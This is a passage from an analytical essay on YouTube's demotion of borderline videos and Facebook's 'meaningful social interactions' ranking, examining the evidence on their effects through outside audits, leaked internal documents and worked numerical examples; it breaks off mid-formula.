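In December 2019 YouTube reported that it had made more than 30 changes since January, and that the time US viewers spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. The figure compares the average for the 28 days from September 17 to October 14, 2019, with the level in January, when YouTube first acted.

The 70% figure leaves out viewing that came through other routes, including subscriptions, search and links from other sites. Suppose people watched 100 hours of borderline video a day before the change, 40 of them through non-subscribed recommendations. A 70% cut removes 28 of those 40 hours, so total viewing of borderline video falls by 28%, or by less if some people find the videos another way. The real split in January 2019 is unknown, but Goodrow wrote that by 2021 borderline videos got most of their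 views from other sources.

A percentage drop also doesn't show how much borderline viewing remained. YouTube said borderline content made up "a fraction of 1%" of US viewing in 2019, and that meditation videos had more daily watch time. On a platform with about two billion monthly users, a fraction of 1% can still be a lot of viewing.

YouTube's published figure compares two periods without a control group. Interest in conspiracy theories rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the demotion, and January 2019 may have been an unusually high starting point, since outside researchers recorded a peak in recommended conspiracy videos shortly before it. YouTube also didn't explain in the post how it identified the videos whose watch time it counted. If it used the same classifier that chose videos for demotion, any video the classifier missed would escape demotion and be missing from the statistics.

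YouTube kept citing the figure to rebut critics. Mozilla's *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work* gives an example from February 2021, when the Anti-Defamation League found that YouTube was much more likely to recommend extremist videos to people who had already watched some. A YouTube spokesman responded that views of such content from recommendations had dropped by more than 70% in the US. He replaced watch time with views and left out "non-subscribed". An average drop across all viewers also doesn't show how much recommendations fell for people who already watch such videos, the group the League's finding was about.

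By 2021 YouTube also aimed to keep views of borderline content from recommendations below 0.5% of all views on the platform, according to Goodrow, who wrote that consumption from recommendations was already "significantly below 1%". In an undated summary, YouTube counts only non-subscribed recommendations toward the target and says the policy had reached every market by March 2021. The target isn't very demanding. It would allow five million recommended borderline views in every billion, and YouTube may have met it in the US from the start, since borderline videos from all sources were only a fraction of 1% of viewing there in 2019.

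### What an anonymous visitor saw

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) is the best outside check on the 70% figure. Chaslot is a former YouTube engineer who became a critic of the company. The data run from October 2018, before the policy, to February 2020. Each day the researchers took the latest video from each of about 1,080 popular news and information channels, recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next, and kept the 1,000 videos recommended most often. They analyzed more than 8 million recommendations in all.

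The researchers built a classifier to estimate how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its title, description, tags, transcript and comments. The comments were the most informative. They tested the classifier on 340 videos they had labeled by hand. Of the videos it flagged, 78% were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial ones. The researchers adjusted their estimates for false alarms but not for missed videos, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

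Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of recommendations around the end of 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in early June 2019. This drop of about 70% is similar to YouTube's figure, but it measures recommendations to an anonymous visitor, while YouTube's measures watch time. The researchers then weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside, because more people see the suggestions next to a popular video. This weighted share peaked at about 6%, was lowest in May 2019, and then rose steadily. By the end of the study it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the policy.

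The channels supplying the videos changed during the rebound. Ten channels that had accounted for more than 20% of recommended conspiracy videos before April 2019 fell below 0.5%, while five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of the five mixed legitimate videos with conspiratorial ones, and Faddoul and colleagues suspect that YouTube was treating them as trusted sources. Similarly, in the invented example of 100 provocative posts, a classifier demotes 70 and the remaining 30 take the top places. Demotion frees up slots in the recommendations, and the ranking system fills them with the highest-scoring videos that remain.

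Success also varied by subject. The researchers found few recommended videos about a flat Earth, miracle cures or September 11, the three examples in YouTube's announcement, and none promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. But YouTube still recommended videos about QAnon, a theory built on anonymous posts by someone claiming access to US government secrets. The researchers conclude from this that YouTube was technically able to demote such videos and was choosing which ones to target. They suggest that the rebound happened because creators learned to avoid demotion, because YouTube automated work that people had been doing by hand, or because it relaxed its criteria after engagement fell or users complained, but they can't tell which from their data.

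Some of the rebound may not involve harmful videos. The study used a classifier for conspiracy theories, which overlap only partly with what YouTube calls borderline. Other researchers checked 28 flagged videos from mainstream news channels and found that most were about UFOs and some were clearly flagged by mistake, such as an interview in which the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson says a UFO doesn't mean aliens. The study also didn't use viewing history, so it can't show whether personalized recommendations improved as much as the default ones.

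### Links on Twitter and Reddit

A video that YouTube no longer recommends can still spread through links on other sites. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, looked for a change in those links during the roughly four months on each side of YouTube's announcement, from October 2018 to the end of May 2019. They searched 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts.

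YouTube doesn't disclose which videos it demotes, so the researchers had to guess. They used the 6,752 conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had identified, every video they could collect from 80 channels that often appeared in that list, and videos from 69 politically extreme or "alternative" channels. There was good reason to include the last group, because researchers at Queensland University of Technology had found that such channels fell from 7.8% of recommendations in the first half of February 2019 to 0.4% in the next two weeks. They used videos from mainstream news channels as a comparison.

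The method, an interrupted time series, estimates whether a trend changed at a known date. For each group of videos, the model was

ln(yₜ + 1) = β₁ ln(vₜ + 1) + β₂ ln(yₜ₋₁ + 1) + β₃Tₜ + β₄dₜ

where *y* is the number of links to that group on day *t* and *v* is the number of links to any YouTube video. *T* is 0 before the announcement and 1 afterwards, and *d* counts the days since. So β₃ captures a sudden jump and β₄ a gradual change. Including *v* matters because links to YouTube as a whole were declining, partly because YouTube had removed a feature that automatically tweeted creators' activity.

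| Group | Videos | Change on Twitter | Change on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | 6,752 | −0.8% a day | −0.6% a day |
| Alternative channels | About 41,000 | −0.4% a day | −0.3% a day |
| Conspiracy-oriented channels | About 86,000 | Not significant | About +16%, as a single jump |
| Mainstream news channels | About 790,000 | +0.2% a day | About +10% as a jump, then +0.1% a day |

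The decline in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks because Faddoul and colleagues had collected only videos that YouTube recommended often. Once YouTube began to demote conspiracy videos, new ones would seldom have made the list, so links to the listed videos could have fallen even if people were sharing new conspiracy videos as much as before. The groups that Buntain and colleagues built from whole channels don't have this problem. Sharing of videos from the alternative channels still declined, which suggests that demotion on YouTube did reduce sharing elsewhere. Sharing of videos from the conspiracy-oriented channels showed no decline, and on Reddit it rose.

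Buntain and colleagues offer two explanations for that gain. The channels may have toned down their videos to avoid falling under the policy, and many of the older conspiracy videos had been deleted or made private. Or YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos with milder ones from the same channels, since those most closely matched what the audience liked, which would have kept sending viewers to the same creators. The study counted links rather than views, and other events in those months could have affected sharing, so it can't show which explanation is right.

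### Real viewers and trained bots

Later studies measured what people with a viewing history see. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations they saw. The study ran from July to December 2020, and the median participant took part for 133 days. About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel.

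Only 3% of participants who didn't already subscribe to an alternative or extremist channel watched a video from one because YouTube recommended it. Most of the viewing came from a small, committed audience, with 1.7% of participants accounting for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels and 0.6% for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones.

These results show that YouTube's 70% figure, which covers only non-subscribed recommendations, could miss much of what viewers of alternative and extremist channels see. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of such channels, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 85%. When someone was watching an alternative channel, nearly half of the recommendations beside the video led to another one.

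Chen and colleagues think YouTube's 2019 changes may explain why recommendations so rarely drew in new viewers, but they have no data from before 2019 for comparison. They also don't know how their participants first found the channels. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a later study, notes that recommendations may have played a part in this. Chen and colleagues' extension recorded only viewing in web browsers, so it would have missed viewing in YouTube's phone app.

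*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) reported less reassuring results from 100,000 bots. The researchers trained each bot on one political leaning, from very left to very right, by having it watch 100 videos with that leaning for 30 seconds each. The bots then followed a chain of up-next recommendations. Channels the researchers had listed as problematic never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but more than 32% of the bots came across at least one, as did up to 40% of the very-right bots.

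The two results are compatible because a small share of recommendations can reach a large share of users. If each recommendation has a 2% chance of coming from a problematic channel, a chain of 20 has about a 33% chance of including at least one. However, Haroon and colleagues' channel list included categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", and many channels in those categories would not be borderline by YouTube's standards.

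*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, 2024) describes a general split between studies in which bots or people follow recommendations by a fixed rule and studies that track real users, who choose what to click. Following a fixed rule leads to ideologically biased recommendations, so the system is at least partly responsible for them. Among real users tracked over many months, viewing of radical content doesn't increase on average, and it correlates closely with what those users read and watch elsewhere. None of these studies supports the early, alarming stories of YouTube radicalizing ordinary viewers.

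People who are open to a particular false claim may still get recommendations for videos about it. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues studied 361 YouTube users in November and December 2020 and found that those who doubted the legitimacy of the US presidential election were more likely to be recommended videos about the election's legitimacy. The sample was not representative, but one would expect an accurate recommendation system to behave this way. By then, YouTube had been demoting borderline videos in the US for almost two years.

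### What happened to watch time

In 2015, before it demoted borderline videos, YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to lower their ranking. The two published accounts of how this affected watch time both come from Goodrow, and they seem at first to conflict.

Goodrow's 2021 post for YouTube says that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with when YouTube didn't limit borderline videos. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier account Goodrow gave for a book by the investor John Doerr. In that account, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

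The two accounts probably describe the same test. Watch time could have dropped by 0.5% in the first three weeks, recovered, and been 0.5% higher by about the eleventh week. The 2021 post leaves out the dip. If the 0.5% gain is an average over the whole period, the later increase must have been larger. For example, if watch time fell steadily to −0.5% over the first three weeks, averaging −0.25%, it would have had to average about +0.8% over the next eight. Neither account gives a margin of error, and only the earlier one mentions a separate comparison group.

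Because watch time dipped at first, this change would have looked like a loss in a typical launch experiment of one or two weeks. Viewers may have needed time to find other things to watch, or to start trusting their homepage again. In this case, a longer test was enough to make watch time reflect quality again, without any change to the metric.

Goodrow uses the tabloid result to answer whether borderline content gets the most engagement, but tabloid videos are not misinformation, and his post gives no equivalent test for videos about miracle cures or a flat Earth. There is reason to expect a different result for those videos. Cunningham finds that reducing low-quality material, such as clickbait, tends to help retention, while reducing sensitive material, such as abuse or very partisan politics, often hurts it. Misinformation shares traits with both kinds, because it disappoints people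 when it proves false but often supports what they already believe.

Goodrow also argues that borderline videos aren't especially engaging. He writes that people upload far more videos claiming the Earth is flat than claiming it is round, but that the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. By then, however, YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for two years, which would reduce their views. An average over all viewers is also weak evidence of how strongly these videos attract the few people who like them.

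### Whose judgment counts

YouTube has defended the policy as something viewers want and as a duty to society. In its 2019 announcement, the company promised "a better experience for the YouTube community". Goodrow cites surveys in which most viewers did not want borderline recommendations and many found such videos upsetting. But he also writes that signals such as clicks, watch time and survey answers "can be overruled" by the company's responsibility to its users and to society.

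The first defense works best for viewers who hardly need the policy, because a system that predicts ratings well will already show few flat-earth videos to people who dislike them. Demotion makes the most difference to the small minority who would rate those videos highly.

The demotion may still benefit some viewers who would have watched these videos. Someone who delays cancer treatment because of a video about orange juice would presumably regret watching it, but a lifelong believer in a flat Earth might never regret watching such videos and would find the recommendations worse without them. YouTube could test whether the demotion helps viewers by exempting a random group from it and asking both groups, months later, how worthwhile their time on the site had been. YouTube's published results measure how much borderline video people watched, so they show that the demotion worked as intended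 but not that viewers were better off.

The policy also benefits YouTube. Goodrow writes that many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos and that such content creates distrust among the public, the press and policymakers. According to Cunningham, platforms often have sincere moral reasons for limiting sensitive content, but prefer to justify their decisions by citing what users want because they fear looking like judges of truth. YouTube has been more open, explicitly including inaccuracy in its published criteria.

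### The objection about lawful speech

By definition, borderline videos don't break YouTube's rules, and most are legal. Buntain and colleagues object that creators can't tell when YouTube has flagged their videos, so they can't challenge the decision. They point out that Twitter and Facebook at least put visible labels on posts the companies judged misleading. The public also has to trust YouTube not to use the same power against videos that threaten its business, such as those calling for regulation of social media.

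Mistakes are likely because borderline videos are rare. If 100 of 10,000 videos are borderline, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 borderline videos and 99 others, so more than half of the demoted videos would be demoted by mistake. YouTube's real error rates may be better or worse, but without notice to creators, few of the mistakes would be discovered.

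YouTube responds that the policy affects only what it recommends. Videos that follow its rules stay available, which the 2019 announcement described as a balance between free speech and responsibility to users. Goodrow says YouTube doesn't remove borderline videos because misinformation changes quickly, often lacks a clear consensus, and can look different depending on a person's background.

This reply is only partly convincing. Goodrow himself says that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search, so a small channel that loses them may lose most of its potential audience. And if there is too little consensus to justify removing a video, there may be too little to justify hiding it from most people. But no creator has a right to be recommended. Any ranking puts some videos below others, and ranking by engagement also favors some kinds of speech.

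Demotion may also provoke less resentment than removal. In May 2020 YouTube took down *Plandemic*, a film with false claims about vaccines and the pandemic. Buntain and colleagues tracked links on Twitter and found that people kept reposting the film to YouTube for the rest of the month, while others moved to BitChute, a video site with little moderation. They suggest that quietly demoting the film might have avoided this, because its supporters could not have pointed to a deleted video as proof of censorship. Demotion may therefore work partly because it is secret, although the secrecy also makes it hard to appeal.

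It is unclear how much of the policy remained in force in 2025 and 2026. The 0.5% target and the worldwide rollout date from 2021, and Chen and colleagues' data on real viewers end in 2020. The policy's reach can also change without any announcement about recommendations, because "borderline" means close to breaking YouTube's own rules. If YouTube drops a rule against a false claim, videos it used to remove can stay up, and whether they reach a large audience then depends on the evaluators and the classifier.

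## Facebook's "time well spent" and meaningful social interactions

On January 11, 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor posts from friends, family and groups over videos and articles from publishers. Unlike YouTube, whose remedies added viewers' ratings and evaluators' judgments, Facebook still relied on what users did, but it changed the weight of each action and gave the most to those that looked like conversation. It called the weighted total "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

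### Why Facebook changed the feed

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave well-being as the reason. He cited research showing that passively consuming media on Facebook, especially video, wasn't as good for people as interacting with one another. *Hard Questions* (2017), a post Facebook published the month before, also linked health and happiness to strong relationships. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

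Zuckerberg wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent", a phrase that critics of the industry had made popular. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, had used it to name his campaign against apps built to hold people's attention. The campaign later became the Center for Humane Technology. By adopting the phrase, Zuckerberg conceded part of the critics' argument, that hours of use are a poor measure of value.

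Facebook's internal documents point to a second reason. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of pages of them in 2021, and the Wall Street Journal was the first to report on them. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. People had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist said in 2020 that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined", though its teams suspected that video and other professional content were partly to blame.

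The two reasons can be compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. But the two reasons conflict when a post starts an argument that people later regret. Such a post harms well-being but increases the number of comments, which Facebook's chosen metric counted.

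### How the points worked

Facebook built the first version in little more than a month at the end of 2017. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents, gives the scale for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as a heart or an angry face, was worth 5, and so was a reshare with no added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. To count as significant, it needed at least five different words or so, although a photo or video was enough for a message or a reshare. (Metz puts a reply to an event invitation at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz mention both 5 and 30 for replies of this kind.)

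Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Facebook used the total to measure its success and arranged the feed to maximize it.

Two invented posts illustrate the scoring. One is a friend's photo of her father on the day he came home from the hospital, and the other attacks a local politician. Each post reaches 100 people, and all the interactions are between friends, for whom the example assumes a multiplier of 1.

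| Action | Points each | Photo of the father | Attack on the politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40 likes, 40 points | 5 likes, 5 points |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10 hearts, 50 points | 20 angry faces, 100 points |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 comments, 60 points | 15 comments, 450 points |
| Reshare with text | 30 | None | 5 reshares, 150 points |
| Total | | 150 points | 705 points |

The photo gets more responses than the attack, 52 to 45, but the attack gets almost five times as many points. Even if the people arguing about the politician were all strangers to one another, the attack would score about 212, still more than the photo.

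Another part of the ranking, called "downstream MSI", widened the gap. The system predicted how much people further along a chain of reshares would comment on a post or share it again, and raised the post in the current viewer's feed accordingly. The published reports don't give the weight of this term. If it counted in full, and each of the five reshares of the attack were likely to add another 100 points, the attack would score 1,205 and the photo would stay at 150. A post could therefore appear near the top of a viewer's feed because strangers were likely to comment on it or reshare it.

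### What the weights measured

To set the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. According to Metz, respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Facebook also studied experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in return. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested three versions of the scale before launch, and that the change was not a "sea change" because likes, comments and shares had already counted.

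This research was mainly about people who receive comments, but a feed has to choose posts for the people who read them. A comment that pleases its recipient may be of no value to the hundred other people who see the post. The experiments with extra feedback fit the internal motive better than the public one, since they showed what would get people to post again. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the document doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

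The weights also departed from one of the survey's findings. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the person resharing and that person's friends. Facebook still made a bare reshare worth five likes and a reshare with text worth thirty.

The multipliers for closeness had better support. One internal memo found that content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and more meaningful to users. But a Facebook friend is often not a close connection. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had made friendship mean less. Because the feed hides dull posts, adding a friend has no downside, and it comes to mean only that this person might someday share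 something interesting. The multipliers would not discount an argument between two such friends as they would one between strangers.

### The 50 million hours

On January 31, 2018, Zuckerberg announced that recent changes had cut time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. Guynn (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg*, reported that these changes began in the last quarter of 2017 and involved showing people fewer viral videos. The cut was about 5% of all time on Facebook, which implies a total of roughly a billion hours a day. Accounts of the 2018 change often credit it with this cut, but the MSI ranking had barely started when Zuckerberg announced the figure.

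Facebook may not have caused the whole drop, either. Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research, had already found in Nielsen's audience data that Facebook use declined in August and September 2017. He thought the company was both responding to a fall in consumption and encouraging one.

The evidence on how MSI itself affected time spent is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted, while the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests from August 2018. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at News Feeds among the things MSI increased. Both could be true if people spent longer in the feed and less time watching videos elsewhere on Facebook. In that case, Facebook sacrificed less than Zuckerberg's public announcement had suggested.

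The gains in use didn't last everywhere. By April 2018 the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased how often people opened the app.

### Satisfaction and well-being

Facebook also surveyed users, so MSI-based ranking is one of the few remedies with a published test against something other than behavior. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results from the leaked documents. In a 2018 holdout test, MSI-based ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If 3,000 of every 10,000 people gave the top answer without it, about 3,015 would give it with it. Other large surveys asked whether people were satisfied with their feeds, found them relevant,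 or saw the people important to them. The differences were either not statistically significant or barely significant.

The stated purpose of the change was to improve well-being. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. A survey this large would usually detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations if the two groups were equal in size, or about 0.03 if only 10,000 people had gone without the new ranking. So if the new ranking made individual users happier than the old one did, the effect was probably tiny.

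Like other long holdouts, though, this one could miss effects on the people who make the posts. If the new rules led a newspaper to write angrier headlines, people in the holdout would see those headlines too, so comparing them with other users would not reveal the harm.

This may explain a result that seems to contradict the small rise in satisfaction. In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. They were comparing their feeds with what they remembered. The new ranking could have been slightly better than the old one at choosing from the posts available that summer, even if the posts themselves had got worse.

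### Publishers and political parties

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive content was doing best on the platform. He cited a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the shares and comments counted as significant, the post earned 870,000 points, or 261,000 at the rate for strangers. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal stories had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

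BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the matter, since its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own research supported part of the complaint. In November 2018 an internal researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative, and that the same pattern held at 13 other publishers and domains. The researcher warned in a memo that some publishers would "take the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

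Political parties gave Facebook's researchers similar accounts. One party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain reported that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Politicians have good reason to blame someone else for their attacks. Still, the parties were admitting to behavior that made them look bad, and parties in several countries described the same incentive.

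Outside data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports figures from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media. In early 2019 engagement was 50% higher than in 2018, and "angry" was the top reaction to political stories. NewsWhip had no comparison group, and Nieman Lab cautions that the same stories might have risen regardless of the ranking.

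When the Journal published its report in 2021, a Facebook spokesman replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said research showed that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before Facebook existed. In a longer statement to Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*), the company added that engaging with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative.

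Political polarization is older than Facebook, which is a good answer to anyone who claims that Facebook created it. The company's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the 2018 formula rewarded publishers and parties for being more divisive than they would otherwise have been. The earlier divisions don't refute that claim. If anything, such a formula has more arguments to reward in a country that is already divided.

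### A proxy with a worse tail

Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed at the time, told CNN in 2018 that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions. But the comments it counted as meaningful interactions are also a form of engagement, so Facebook had moved weight from one proxy to another. The second proxy was more likely to fail among the highest-scoring posts.

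One reason is that the new proxy had no natural limit. A person can watch at most 24 hours of video in a day and can like a post only once, but two people who are angry with each other can exchange dozens of comments. Facebook seems to have run into this problem, because the documents that Cameron and colleagues list include a plan to keep bullying, engagement bait and excessive commenting from adding to the metric.

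Reshares have even less of a limit. Suppose each reshare leads to *s* further reshares on average, with *s* below 1. A single reshare then produces a total of

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

reshares, counting itself. If *s* is 0.5, the total is 2. If *s* is 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. So a small increase in how much a post provokes people can double its expected reach, and the downstream term rewarded posts for exactly that. Scores like these tend to have very large values at the top, which is the condition under which El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis predicts the most harm from strict selection.

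Facebook's researchers found that the most reshared posts were not the best ones, which made large scores harmful. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had seen the same pattern on other platforms, where quality and sharing were often negatively related, especially for posts with long chains of reshares or high predicted downstream engagement.

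The most-shared news story on Facebook in early 2019 was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be in the area of Waco, Texas. It got nearly twice as many shares as the runner-up. The headline said "in Our Area" without naming Waco, and Nieman Lab concludes that many people shared it because they thought it was about their own town. Most of them were sharing a warning that was no use to them or their friends. They may well have cared about the people they were warning, so a metric based on caring interactions would count the item as a great success.

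None of this is a measurement of the highest-reach posts before and after January 2018. Facebook's finding that these posts were worse than average comes from 2020, and there is no matching figure from 2017, when the top posts may have been bad in other ways. The case that the top posts got worse rests on the formula's design, what researchers found among reshares, and what publishers and political parties said they did in response.

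### Changing the weights

Facebook's staff proposed fixes early on. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who neither follow nor are friends with the original poster. In May the company announced two changes in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019). It had begun asking people to list their closest friends, to better predict whose posts they wanted to see, and it had surveyed people about which links were worthwhile. The first change directly addressed the problem that being friends on Facebook is a weak sign of closeness.

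In the spring of 2020, Facebook next reduced the downstream term for civic and health posts, after tests showed that doing so also reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but did not think Facebook could "go broad". She added: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

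That condition meant that fixes to the faulty metric were judged by the same metric. In the invented example, a feed that shows the photo in place of the attack loses 555 points. Any change that works by removing arguments will lower a metric that counts arguments, whether or not it helps users. Zuckerberg's worry was legitimate, because Facebook had adopted MSI partly in response to people drifting away. But Facebook could have checked for that with daily user counts and satisfaction surveys instead of the number of comments.

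In December 2019 Facebook still gave all reactions the same weight. It cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points during 2020, and in September it announced internally that the value would fall to zero around October 1, along with the value of deleted comments and single-character comments. Research wasn't the only factor in the choice of zero, since a July planning document describes a discussion with communications staff about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

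In the example, the cut to zero lowers the score of the attack on the politician by 100 points to 605, still four times the photo's score. Most of the attack's points come from comments, and a furious five-word comment counts as much as a kind one.

Facebook went further in 2021, but only for political posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that it stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise civic posts in the ranking. The attack would then score only 5 points, from its five likes, and rank far below the photo. An equally bitter argument about a celebrity's divorce would still score 605. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. By then Facebook had also begun asking users whether posts were "good for the world" and using the answers to demote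 some posts.

### Whether time spent remained a goal

Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that he did not give the News Feed or Instagram teams goals to increase the time people spend. The states that sued the company in 2023 quoted this statement in their complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces. Since then, lawsuits against Meta (the parent company's name since 2021) have made many internal documents public.

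Court filings and testimony confirm that time spent was a goal until about when Facebook changed its feed. Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, quotes Zuckerberg in newly unsealed filings as wanting teenagers' time to be "our top goal of 2017". In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026, he agreed that time spent had been a major engagement goal. *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (Lee, 2026) reports that he said Meta had focused on other metrics since "sometime during 2017".

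The later documents mostly concern Instagram, and they are harder to reconcile with what Zuckerberg told Congress. *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) describes the evidence from a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. In one document Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, wrote that his "stretch goal" for Reels, the short videos Instagram introduced in 2020, was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. A document from 2022 listed "milestones" for average daily use, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that milestones are results the company expects if it does good work, not goals.

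A forecast differs from a target, and a company can track time spent without rewarding a team for raising it. Mosseri's stretch goal is a target, though he described it as a personal one. Zuckerberg also called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. In 2018 he had told Facebook's users that they could spend less time on the site while that time became more valuable.

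Testimony from August 2026 suggests that concern about time spent on the app could still determine Meta's product decisions. George Volichenko, a former data scientist at the company, told a jury in Oakland that Meta had forbidden his team to turn on safety settings for teenagers by default, amid fears that teenagers would spend less time on the app (Los Angeles Times, *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media*, 2026). Meta settled a day or so later, so the jury never decided whether his account was true. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) reports that the company agreed to pay nearly $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states.

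The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which ruled for Meta in an antitrust case, describes the company's goal more bluntly as getting users "to spend as much time on its apps as possible". The judge was explaining why Meta would have no reason to hide posts that people want to see, not deciding what targets its teams had, so the sentence is better evidence of the company's incentives than of its formal goals.

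According to the same opinion, by January 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends, and most of it watching videos. The judge attributed this largely to friends posting less, a decline that the 2018 MSI change was supposed to reverse. Users said in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends. But when Facebook raised the amount of such content by 20% for some people and lowered it by 20% for others, time spent barely changed in either group. The judge took this as a sign that users don't much want the friend content they ask for. That conclusion follows only if time spent measures what people value, and the experiment, as the opinion describes it, didn't ask users what they valued.

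## Facebook's quality counter-metrics and demotion rules

Facebook's formula for meaningful interactions pushed up posts that people argued about, but other rules pushed posts down. Mark Zuckerberg explained the reasoning for these rules in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, an essay of November 15, 2018, which the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released among its emails. He wrote that wherever Facebook draws the line between allowed and banned content, people engage more with posts the closer they are to it, even if they say afterwards that they didn't like them. He gave no figures but said the pattern held for almost every kind of content, including revealing photos and insults that fall just short of hate speech.

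Zuckerberg wanted to demote posts more heavily the closer they came to the line for banned content, so that creators would lose their reason to approach it. Some people had suggested banning more content instead, but he replied that this would only move the problem, because the posts nearest the new line would then get the most engagement.

The demotion has to be quite strong to do that. Let *x* be a post's closeness to the line, from 0 for a harmless post to 1 for one that is barely allowed, and suppose that engagement is 100(1 + x), so that it doubles along the way. If Facebook's penalty grows steadily until it halves the reach of posts at the line, reach becomes

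100(1 + x)(1 − x/2)

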